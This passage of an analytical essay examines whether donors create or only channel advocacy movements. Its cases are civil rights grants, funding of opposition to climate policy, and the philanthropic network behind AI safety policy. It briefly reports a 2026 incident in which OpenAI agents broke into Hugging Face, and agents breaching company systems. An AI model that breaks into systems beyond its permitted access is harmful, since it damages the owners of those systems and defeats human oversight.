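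Matching text also becomes harder to interpret. People now ask the same few chatbots to help them write to their representatives, so their letters may share phrases without anybody planning it. In the earlier invented example, identical rare phrasing appeared in half of campaigns and in 1% of cases without one, a likelihood ratio of 50. If campaigns now rewrite their scripts so that only 10% show such phrasing, and shared chatbots raise the rate without a campaign to 3%, the ratio falls to a little over 3. Finding the phrasing then raises a 20% chance of a campaign only to 45%. The new figures are also invented, but both changes lower the ratio. Finding no copied text becomes nearly useless as evidence too. It would have lowered the chance from 20% to 11% under the old figures, but lowers it only to 19% under the new ones.

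Rewording posts doesn't change their timing or the links they share, so searching for accounts that retweet the same messages within a minute of each other still works on campaigns whose operators don't spread out their activity. Software can add random delays, though, and some of the early Chinese and Iranian operations avoided the pattern without it. Other evidence is harder to disguise: when an operator created the accounts, who paid the contractor, what the organizers told participants in private, and whether the person named on a comment remembers sending it. Most of it is in records outside the posts, like those that exposed the Korean, Indian and American campaigns.

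## Two funded movements with known histories

Grant records and private letters survive from many campaigns that never ended in court. Researchers have spent decades studying these records for two American movements that rich patrons partly funded: the struggle for Black civil rights, and the network of think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups that opposes policies to limit climate change.

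A patron creates a movement if people would not have acted without the patron's money, and channels one if people were already acting and the money affects which of their organizations grow or which goals those organizations pursue.

### Protest came before the money

*Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, tested whether grants from wealthy foundations explained why Black protest grew when it did. Resource mobilization theory suggests they might, since it holds that movements rise and fall with their money. Jenkins and Eckert compared the timing of grants with the dates of protests and other events reported in newspapers. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, they found that people mobilized first and outside funding came later, peaking after the protests had. They also asked whether the money had co-opted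 the movement or channeled it.

The origins of particular protests fit this order. The political scientist Jo Freeman writes that a few college students, not the leaders of the national organizations, planned the 1960 sit-in at a North Carolina lunch counter. The idea then spread through the news and students' own contacts. Black community leaders in Montgomery, Alabama, decided on the 1955 bus boycott and organized it through churches. The boycott was thoroughly coordinated, but its planners belonged to the community it was meant to help.

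Funders may have started giving late partly because success looked unlikely. In 1959, according to the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), there was no sign that Congress would pass a strong civil rights law. Southern Democrats could block a bill in committee, weaken it with amendments or filibuster it in the Senate. The committee that published the report presses foundations to fund social movements, so it has an interest in how people remember this giving.

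### Radical protest and moderate budgets

The money did not reach every group equally. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines asked whether radical groups had hurt the movement by frightening away its supporters. His measure was exogenous income, which Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, lists as money from individuals, churches, labor unions, foundations, corporations and other organizations. Haines found that as some groups became more militant, outside funding for the moderate ones increased. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect.

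The Wisconsin slides chart seven organizations' income from 1952 to 1970, and the differences are large. The scale has to reach $16 million a year to include the National Urban League, which concentrated on social services. A scale of $3.5 million is enough for the other six, which include the NAACP, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the more militant Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

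Yearly totals for seven organizations can't show how much of the increase the radicals caused, because riots, televised police violence and new laws could have moved donors to give even if every group had stayed moderate. The chart is more useful as a warning against inferring opinion from funding. Someone in 1970 who judged Black opinion by the size of each group's budget would have concluded that it was overwhelmingly moderate, but the budgets partly reflected which groups white donors felt comfortable with.

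### A grant that changed a goal

Donors can choose which organizations to fund without changing what each one pursues. Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) argues that one patron did change what the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was fighting for. She calls this "movement capture," in which private funders use their money to influence a vulnerable organization's decisions.

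The patron was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, who despised capitalism, had refused a million-dollar inheritance. *Garland's Million, or the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) recounts how the activist Roger Baldwin and the novelist Upton Sinclair urged him to take the money and have a board give it away. Garland told the board not to try to control its grantees. Its first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, totaled less than $3,400 and paid to publicize a federal bill against lynching, then the NAACP's main concern.

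In May 1929 the board stopped accepting applications and decided to fund only projects that its own members or committees sponsored. Over the following year its treasurer, Morris Ernst, pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a plan with costs. White stalled, then asked Ernst to tell him specifically what he wanted, adding "I will give you what you want". When he sent the draft, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship".

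In 1930 the board voted six to five for a plan that offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing. The program no longer aimed to fight lynching. The Great Depression then destroyed much of the fund's wealth, and the NAACP received only $10,000. Its lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that this would cover only one issue and chose education. The campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools.

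To check that the NAACP's priorities had changed, Francis read the minutes of 11 board meetings a year from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they mentioned racial violence, labor, education and voting. Racial violence came up most often every year until 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply. These counts may overstate how far the leaders' own priorities had moved, because a large grant gives a board a lot of business to discuss. The letters are better evidence, because in them White asked his patron what to propose.

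Other scholars think the NAACP was poor, made a strategic choice to take the best offer it had, and won. Legal History Blog's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020) announced an exchange in which Francis and Witt, a Yale legal historian, debated the two readings. Francis accepts that the need for money partly explains what happened, but thinks the strategic reading hides how unequal the NAACP and the fund were. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation and no donor of $1,000 or more had supported the NAACP.

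Her own evidence also shows that the NAACP influenced the fund. James Weldon Johnson, one of the NAACP's leaders, sat on the fund's board and on the committee that proposed the lawsuits. The fund's first priority was organized labor, but the committee told it that more money for unions would be "like pouring water down a sink". So Johnson and his allies moved the fund toward civil rights while the fund moved the NAACP away from its campaign against lynching. The influence was less one-sided than "capture" implies, but the fund still had a real effect on the NAACP's goal.

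Organizers still describe small versions of the same problem. One wrote in The Forge, a magazine for organizers, that a funder's money paid for the job but that the publicity stunts that came with it distracted from the local coalition's own ideas.

The Garland Fund did not create the demand for civil rights. Black Americans wanted both safety from mobs and decent schools before Garland gave away his money, but he and his board affected which of those demands got lawyers.

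### Mapping the opposition to climate policy

The movement against climate policy had far more money. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change* reports that the sociologist Robert Brulle, in a study published in 2014, traced nearly $560 million in grants from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010. The money went to 91 conservative organizations that worked wholly or partly to cast doubt on climate change and the need to act on it. According to Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate*, Brulle found that the groups' combined annual income averaged just above $900 million.

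That second figure covers everything the groups did, so it doesn't measure spending on climate. The groups include large think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, which work on many other subjects. The foundation grants averaged about $70 million a year, or roughly 8% of the groups' income.

Brulle's data can be drawn as a network in which each donor and recipient is a node and each grant is a tie between two nodes. The simplest measure of a node's importance is its degree, the number of ties it has, so a foundation that supports 40 groups has a higher degree than one that gives a larger sum to a single group. Organizations can also be tied by the people they share, and the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell used such ties in two studies published a week apart in November 2015. A fellowship from the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for part of his research.

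For Farrell (2015), in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, the nodes were 164 organizations and 4,556 people with ties to them, such as board members. He then converted this into a map of organizations alone, joining two of them whenever they shared a person. To find the influential ones, he calculated each organization's betweenness centrality, which measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two others:

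betweenness of a group = the sum, over every pair of other groups, of (shortest routes between the pair that pass through the group ÷ all shortest routes between the pair)

Suppose a coal lobby and a religious charity share no people, but a think tank shares a board member with each. The think tank is the only link between them, so it scores 1 for that pair. If a second think tank also shares people with both, each think tank scores one half. A group with a high score is well placed to pass on ideas, contacts and money.

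Farrell used tax records to find which groups had received money from ExxonMobil or from foundations belonging to the Koch family, owners of an oil and chemicals conglomerate. Those groups had significantly higher centrality, but neither their total wealth nor the amount they had received made a significant difference. He concluded that a grant of any size marked entry into a small circle of influence.

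The circle is real in the data, but that doesn't mean any of its members planned a message together. A map that connects groups through shared people gets dense quickly, because one speaker with ties to ten groups creates 45 ties among them. A map of the churches that organized the Montgomery boycott would also have been dense. The ties would be evidence of staging only if they were denser than those in comparable movements that nobody staged, and Farrell mapped only one side.

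The choice of organizations is also disputed. A writer on the political right objected in Philanthropy Daily that the list mixed think tanks with corporate lobbies, foreign groups and bodies that seldom deal with the environment, such as the International Republican Institute, which promotes democracy abroad. Some of this is hard to avoid. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a worldwide study of such groups, calls them a hard-to-reach population whose links are opaque and sometimes deliberately hidden, so researchers rely on conference records and lists that scholars and activists have compiled.

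*The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy* (Farrell, 2019) later looked at how far the same network had spread among American donors. According to Physics World's *Machine learning reveals links between climate misinformation and philanthropy*, only 30 people from the network were active in organized philanthropy in 1997, and ten years later the number had grown by 443%, to about 160. This shows growing access to donors, but not which side was persuading the other.

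### What funded and unfunded groups wrote

Farrell's other 2015 study, *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change*, compared the groups' writing. He collected everything they had produced on climate change from 1993 to 2013, 40,785 texts containing more than 39 million words. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, notes that 84 of the 164 groups had taken Exxon or Koch money.

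Nobody could read all of that consistently, so Farrell used a topic model. The program looks for words that tend to appear together, such as "plants", "growth" and "carbon", and treats each such cluster as a topic. It then treats each text as a mixture of topics:

probability of a word in a text = the sum, over all topics, of (the topic's share of the text × the word's probability within that topic)

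The computer finds the shares and probabilities that best fit the texts, and a person decides what to call each topic. Farrell's version also took account of the year of each text and whether its publisher had corporate funding, according to the Yale press release *Study looks at the role of corporate funding in climate change discussion* (Shelton, 2015). He could therefore compare how groups with and without corporate funding changed over time.

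Funded groups wrote more and more about energy production, the benefits of carbon dioxide and climate change as a natural long-term cycle, while unfunded groups' attention to these topics stayed flat. From 2007 to 2013, funded groups also wrote more about temperature trends, and unfunded groups wrote less. *Here's a Look at the Memes That Climate Denialists Are Funding*, an article in the left-leaning magazine Mother Jones, dates the surge in the carbon dioxide argument to around 2008 and says the unfunded groups never took it up.

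The comparison with unfunded groups makes this evidence much stronger than a list of donors would be. The Christian Science Monitor links the temperature theme to claims of a "pause" in global warming, which drew wide media attention. That attention might have explained the surge if the study had covered only funded groups, but the unfunded groups saw the same news and moved in the opposite direction.

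In the network study, Farrell also measured how closely each group's writing resembled 14,943 news texts on climate from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Times* and *USA Today*. He turned each text into a list of numbers representing its vocabulary, and calculated the cosine similarity of two lists, A and B:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

Scores run from 0, for two texts with no similarity, to 1, for two that use the same words in the same proportions. Texts from groups with corporate funding were more similar to news coverage than texts from groups without it. After adjustment for a group's age, type, wealth, focus and centrality, the gap was 3.29 on a scale where each passing year added 0.45, so corporate funding corresponded to about seven years of the general trend. Being an advocacy group corresponded to a difference of 8.04, more than twice as large.

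This is evidence that the funded groups and the newspapers used overlapping vocabulary, which is weaker than evidence that the groups changed the news. Farrell compared texts from the same year, so we don't know whose wording came first. The Christian Science Monitor adds that the study did not separate news from opinion or consider the words' context, so an article quoting a claim to refute it could have raised the score.

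### Did donors shape the message or choose it?

The divergence between funded and unfunded groups could reflect influence, where the money changed what a group wrote, or selection, where donors picked groups that already wrote what they liked or were about to. In Yale's release, Farrell said that corporate funding had, over time, "aligned their messages". He was more cautious in the paper, where, as Philanthropy Daily points out, he wrote that his correlations "cannot untangle with certainty all of the microlevel causal processes".

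Donors probably choose some groups for traits the groups already have. According to Scientific American, the groups Brulle studied and their wealthy donors often share libertarian views. A donor who already agrees with a group doesn't need to give it instructions. Farrell told The Christian Science Monitor that money goes to groups at the center of the network because they are better organized and connected, which makes centrality partly a cause of the funding.

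The favorite arguments were also old. *Foundations of climate change denial*, a review of the research, describes 224 documents that 14 conservative think tanks posted from 1990 to 1997. One of their three main claims was that global warming would be beneficial. So the funded groups that promoted carbon dioxide as beneficial around 2008 were reviving an existing argument, which donors could have found if they had looked for it. But selection alone doesn't easily explain why the argument grew among funded groups at that time and not among the others.

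On other subjects, funding seems to have made little difference. DeSmog reports that funded and unfunded groups attacked the climate campaigner Al Gore about equally, and differed little on cap-and-trade, a policy that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. If donors had been dictating messages, we would most expect a gap on cap-and-trade, since the policy would have cost oil companies money. Perhaps opponents of regulation would have opposed it anyway, without funding.

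Three kinds of evidence could separate influence from selection. The first is a change in a group's message after it receives a grant. In his network study, Farrell recorded only whether a group had received Exxon or Koch money at any time from 1993 to 2013. A group that got its first grant in 2010 would count as funded in 1995 too, so readers can't use the data to compare what it wrote before and after the grant.

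The second is a comparison with similar groups that got nothing, made over the same years:

effect of the grant = (funded group's change) − (similar unfunded group's change)

Suppose a think tank devotes 4% of its writing to the benefits of carbon dioxide before a grant and 14% after it, while a similar unfunded one goes from 4% to 6%. The estimated effect of the grant is the difference between those increases, 8 percentage points. If the funded think tank had already been increasing that share for years, the donor may have funded it because of that rise, and the estimate would be too high. The two groups must also be alike. Philanthropy Daily's complaint about the list matters because a foreign institute or a coal lobby is a poor comparison for an American think tank. *Hall of Mirrors*, the study of corporate giving and public comments, came closer to this design because it examined what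 nonprofits submitted shortly after a grant.

Researchers have struggled to get enough data for such comparisons. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, a later attempt to connect particular donors with particular claims, had only 14 observations left after matching funding records to texts. With so few, one unusual think tank can create or hide a pattern.

Internal documents are the third kind of evidence, and they can settle the matter for the people who wrote them, as White's letters did for the NAACP. For the climate movement, *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a literature review, describes documents released through lawsuits and freedom of information requests. Analysts who studied them concluded that large fossil fuel companies had worked for decades through trade associations and front organizations to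 mislead people about climate risks. The documents are strong evidence of hidden sponsorship by those companies, but they don't show that a grant from Exxon determined what an established think tank wrote in 2008. Researchers would need letters between the two to find out.

### Sequence, dependence and dissent

| Test | Civil rights | Opposition to climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence: did the belief come before the money? | Yes for the protests. For the NAACP's school lawsuits, the patron's plan came first. | No for the industry's front groups. For think tanks, the order is mostly unknown. |
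| Dependence: how few donors paid? | Churches, students and members sustained the protests. One fund paid for the first stage of the lawsuits. | Two corporate sources reached about half of the 164 groups. The other half had neither. |
| Dissent: did grantees contradict patrons? | Yes, mostly in private. | Farrell's studies did not measure it. |

Both movements get mixed scores because each contained several kinds of organization. A single verdict on the civil rights movement would average a student sit-in with a foundation's legal program, and one on climate skeptics would average a front group with a think tank that has its own endowment.

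The best test of a movement's dependence on a donor is what happens when the donor leaves. The Garland Fund's losses cut a program of four issues to one, so the lawsuits depended heavily on the fund. Philanthropy Daily suspected that ExxonMobil's grants to free-market environmental groups had fallen substantially by 2015, though the writer called this an informed guess. If so, the groups kept putting more emphasis on several of their themes while one of their main donors was withdrawing. They may have found other donors or believed what they were writing.

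The NAACP's letters show a problem with the dissent test, which can miss disagreement expressed only in private. White resisted Ernst by delaying, and Johnson privately advised him on how to get the NAACP's own plans into the program. The proposal that reached the board did not mention this disagreement, and many historians later took education to be the NAACP's own preference. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, *The Crisis*, was more open. In 1918 he had published an attack on white philanthropies that worked "for the Negro" and not with him. In 1930 he complained that the Garland Fund's board had deliberately shut *The Crisis* out of the grant. White replied that he had put the magazine in his draft and that the final proposal had left it out.

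## The philanthropic network behind AI safety policy

Coefficient Giving is the patron in the AI debate that most resembles the Garland Fund. It pays for much of the research and policy work on AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011. It was called GiveWell Labs and then Open Philanthropy before taking its present name in 2025. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put its giving so far at $7 billion, most of it from the couple's fortune. Coefficient also spends heavily on global health and farm animal welfare. Its founders and many of its early employees sympathized with effective altruism.

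Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but that most voters would not back. Neither he nor most of the think tanks and laboratories he funds claim to speak for the public, so astroturfing is a poor description of most of the network. The more serious charge is that a few donors have paid for so many researchers, staffers and institutes that the donors' opinion looks like a consensus of experts.

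### What the grants paid for

Individual grants are easier to check than totals. The Redwood figure below comes from Smith, and the FAR.AI figure comes from the grantee's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Longterm Wiki reproduces the funder's records of two think-tank grants, one in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* and the other in its *Grant* entry for SeedAI. The Horizon figures come from a critical Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

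| Recipient | Amount | Date | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $36 million from Coefficient | November 2025 | Technical research |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million in commitments from several funders | 2025 | Technical research and building up the field |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 over two years from Open Philanthropy | 2025 | Think tank on AI policy |
| SeedAI | $1,610,178 from Open Philanthropy | March 2025 | Policy, including AI testing |
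| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy, and $11.8 million from Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna nonprofit | Good Ventures gift in 2023 | Fellowships in government and think tanks |

The two technical groups received about $66 million and the three policy groups about $28 million. Five recipients are too few to represent a funder with more than 2,600 grants on record, but they show why a single total for "AI safety" is hard to interpret. Both think-tank grants were also for general support, which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money, so the grant record doesn't show how much went into studies and how much into persuading legislators.

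Technical research can also become political. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyze the breach. Berger said that such oversight groups "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood, a Coefficient grantee, therefore helped establish the facts of an incident that other grantees could cite in arguing for regulation. But OpenAI chose Redwood, and the company had little reason to pick investigators who would exaggerate the breach.

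Coefficient Giving also looks for people to start new groups. Its 2026 call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" and invites readers to take one on. The Garland Fund did something similar in 1929, and McCarthy and Zald would have expected new groups to form where funding was available.

*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement would also pay for news coverage of AI. Such grants raise the same problem that Bertrand and colleagues found in public comments. A reader who sees a think tank's warning and a news story about the same danger may count them as two independent sources when related donors paid for both. Whether that happens depends on how clearly the outlet discloses the grant.

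### Fellows in Congress

Horizon attracted the earliest prominent criticism. It trains specialists in AI and biosecurity, places them in government offices and think tanks, and can pay their salaries while they work there. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to do this.

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) retold the story in *Fortune*, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and called the influence covert. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main allies on it had one of the fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress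 toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately.

Lazzaro's article included no response from Open Philanthropy or Horizon. Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that it does not take policy positions or screen applicants for ideology, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. The newspaper's count supports part of this. Nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. The newspaper also found that some fellows had published essays attacking the apocalyptic arguments of effective altruists.

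These replies answer the charge of partisanship better than the charge about attention. A fellowship for experts in AI and biosecurity can change what an office spends its time on even if no fellow recommends a vote. The funder helps choose the subject before any applicants are screened.

There is little evidence that fellows changed particular laws. The Examiner's main example is Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. Effective altruists tend to support limits on chip exports to China, but so do national security hawks with no connection to them, so the bill would have been nearly as likely without a fellow. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had played a part. A before-and-after comparison, which Farrell's climate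 data did not allow, would provide better evidence.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sees a conflict of interest regardless of what the fellows did. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress," he told the Examiner. The "AI industry" label is only partly right, because Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic, but the seed money came from a foundation, not an AI company. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, almost six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. Companies must register their lobbyists and report that spending, whereas a fellow works in the office as a staff member.

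Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to recommend Horizon to donors, reports more than 50 placements and says that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge treats this as proof of success, while the Examiner cites the same pattern as a sign of lasting influence.

Horizon is open about much of this. It publishes profiles of its fellows, and the Open Philanthropy grants are on record. The source of the millions of dollars it has received from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation is less clear. The foundation passes on money for many rich people in technology, and donors can give through such a fund without the public learning who chose the recipient.

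### From one billion dollars to $2.9 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of what she calls AI panic, has done the most to map the network. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that by November 2025 she had documented hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. Besides Moskovitz, the donors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022.

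Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map puts the total near $2.9 billion, with about $2.03 billion (70%) from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's spending grew quickly in 2026, but funding overall may not have nearly tripled in eleven months, as the total did. Totals like these also rise when researchers find older grants or include more kinds of organization. The two figures measure growth only if both maps used the same criteria for what to include.

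The 2025 map already included university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, so a grant to study how a language model works counted toward the same total as a grant to lobby for a law. Like Brulle's figure of $900 million a year for groups opposing climate policy, the total reflects the organizations' capacity, not their campaign spending.

Other estimates also depend heavily on which spending they include. In 2026 the conservative Bull Moose Project reported that a network centered on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and had pledges of $37.8 billion more. The *New York Post* used the first figure as evidence that "doomers" were spending a fortune. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called this deceptive. The report's own figure for candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organizations was $611 million, about a tenth of the total.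 Coefficient has only ever given away $7 billion to all causes, and in July 2026 it announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities. The $5.9 billion therefore probably includes grants for causes unrelated to AI, such as global health.

Projections are larger still and deserve less weight. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion. The estimate covers every cause the new donors might choose. When Smith asked how much would come to Coefficient, Berger said "we have basically no idea". Anthropic listed in November 2026, and its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. By the time *Inside Anthropic's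 culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) appeared nine days later, that value had fallen toward $1 trillion, so any donation forecast based on the first-day price would already have been far too high.

Even the best of these totals can only partly test an accusation that advocacy was staged. Grant data can show that the groups share a large funder, but not what the funder asked for, whether the groups would have taken the same positions without the money, or how many other people agree with them.

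### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks drew a much stronger conclusion from the same research. In November 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI, he wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", saying effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on propaganda. Sacks is also a venture capitalist who has long argued for leaving the technology industry unregulated.

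An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that the group supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, said the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt portrayed it. He also said that most people feared cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaire donors feared extinction.

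Adelstein's second point is a useful test, because a campaign that manufactured public fear should have spread the fear it was paying for. In 2025 the mismatch counted against Sacks. It counts for less now, since the *Politico* poll that Forlini reported in September 2026 showed that fear of extinction was common. The poll alone doesn't prove Sacks right, because AI agents had by then broken into real companies' systems, and a shared shock of that size could have made the fear more common without any donor's help.

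Sacks's evidence was a survey in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The gap could have many causes, including different experiences of economic growth and different freedom to criticize national industries. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. If American donors had produced American distrust, we would expect the United States to stand out from other rich democracies, but its figure was close to those of Canada and the Netherlands.

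Weiss-Blatt makes a narrower claim than Sacks. She concluded that the ecosystem was "a top down one" and not a grassroots movement. This is largely right about the professional groups, most of which depend on patrons, but it doesn't show that public opinion also came from those patrons.

In September 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it regards as censorship by governments and technology companies, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*. The paper described a different mechanism, a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming results, subsidized journalists report them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. Each step is plausible, and none requires a plan, because everyone involved could be following their own incentives. However, a company that commissions its own evaluations also has a reason to prefer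 an evaluator who finds little wrong, which works against the loop.

### A field that talks to itself

People who read the same forums, train in the same programs and apply to the same donors may come to agree without being told to. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined this possibility in a 2024 article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is a community's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They looked at how AI safety's culture forms through online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research, and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, so that newcomers learn which problems matter from the same people who judge their answers.

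Their account explains how sincere people could share a view that reflects their surroundings as much as the evidence. But it is critical of the movement's influence and has no comparison group. Many academic fields also recruit, train and reward their own members.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) offer a comparison in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which uses co-authorship to examine whether AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions. (Dani Roytburg, the lead researcher, is not the *Fortune* reporter.) The researchers began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed these to 6,442 using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a check with a language model. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total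 number of safety and ethics keywords, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 pure ethics. They then scored each author from that author's papers and connected people who had written together.

In the study, 83.1% of ties joined people from the same community. The figure was 73.5% for ties involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the overall figure to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%, so a fairly small number of people link the two fields. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

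The safety network's insularity is weak evidence of its donors' influence, because ethics researchers are almost as insular and the donors did not build the ethics community. Ethics researchers have different intellectual roots and often regard the donors' concerns as a distraction.

The 83.1% figure also overstates the separation. Two people who write a pure safety paper together both receive a safety score from that paper, so the method itself makes co-authors look alike. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with 1,000 random versions in which they shuffled the labels or rewired the ties, but either change also breaks this link between co-authorship and scores, so the comparison can't correct for it. More than half of the authors with at least two papers, 2,328 out of 4,564, had a mixed score, so many researchers evidently use the vocabulary of both fields.

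Researchers who mostly cite and work with their friends need some other way to catch errors. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie coded all the papers alone. The pilot can't show that safety research is unusually bad at this, because it had no matching sample of ordinary AI papers, where Navaie thinks independent checking is also limited. It does mean that agreement among alignment researchers should count for less than agreement in a field where people routinely repeat each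 other's work.

Roytburg and Miller note that both communities object to unrestrained AI development and that the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI research drew broad support. By the independence test, this agreement supports the general case for oversight, since people with different social ties and theories reached the same conclusion. It lends much less support to the specific fear of extinction, which many ethics researchers consider a diversion from harms already happening.

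### The ideas came before the institutions

People discussed the danger of AI systems with goals their makers can't control before there was funding to address it. Navaie credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first setting out alignment as a separate, preventive problem, in works of 2011 and 2014. Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for longer. Coefficient became interested about ten years ago, according to Berger, who was a little skeptical when he joined.

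In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky had co-founded, and declined to recommend it to donors. Open Philanthropy later gave several grants to the same group, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the sequence test, this is good evidence that the funder did not invent the fear, because it resisted the idea in public before changing its mind and funding the group.

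Most of the policy institutions, by contrast, came after the funding. Horizon began with Open Philanthropy's seed money, and by Berger's account Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. Project Tailwind has money and is looking for founders. The pattern resembles that of the NAACP's school lawsuits. Donors strongly influenced how many people in Washington would work on the risks of advanced AI and which version of the concern those people would know best, though they did not create the concern.

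### Donors who own the same shares

Coefficient has started to rely less on its founders. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy, Tuna said Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Berger's comparisons with the Gates Foundation imply that Coefficient gave away between $800 million and $1 billion that year, so other donors supplied roughly a fifth to a quarter of the money. These figures cover all its causes, and the share within AI may be different.

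Some grantees have also diversified their funding. FAR.AI's main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one withdrew, FAR.AI would shrink but could probably continue. Redwood, with a single grant of $36 million, looks more vulnerable to losing a funder.

But separate donors may lose the ability to give at the same time. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and the expected new donors are largely Anthropic and OpenAI employees. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for an AI safety strategy meeting, Chen (2026) suspected that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI, and asked how likely the leading companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*,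 Stan (2026) concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

If the network's advocates persuaded governments to halt AI development, AI companies' share prices would probably fall, and much of the advocates' future funding would fall with them. This complicates the claim that the warnings are a marketing device, since success would cost the donors money. It also creates a problem for the movement, because a group that hopes for a large grant from Anthropic's employees has a reason to prefer moderate proposals that let Anthropic stay in business.

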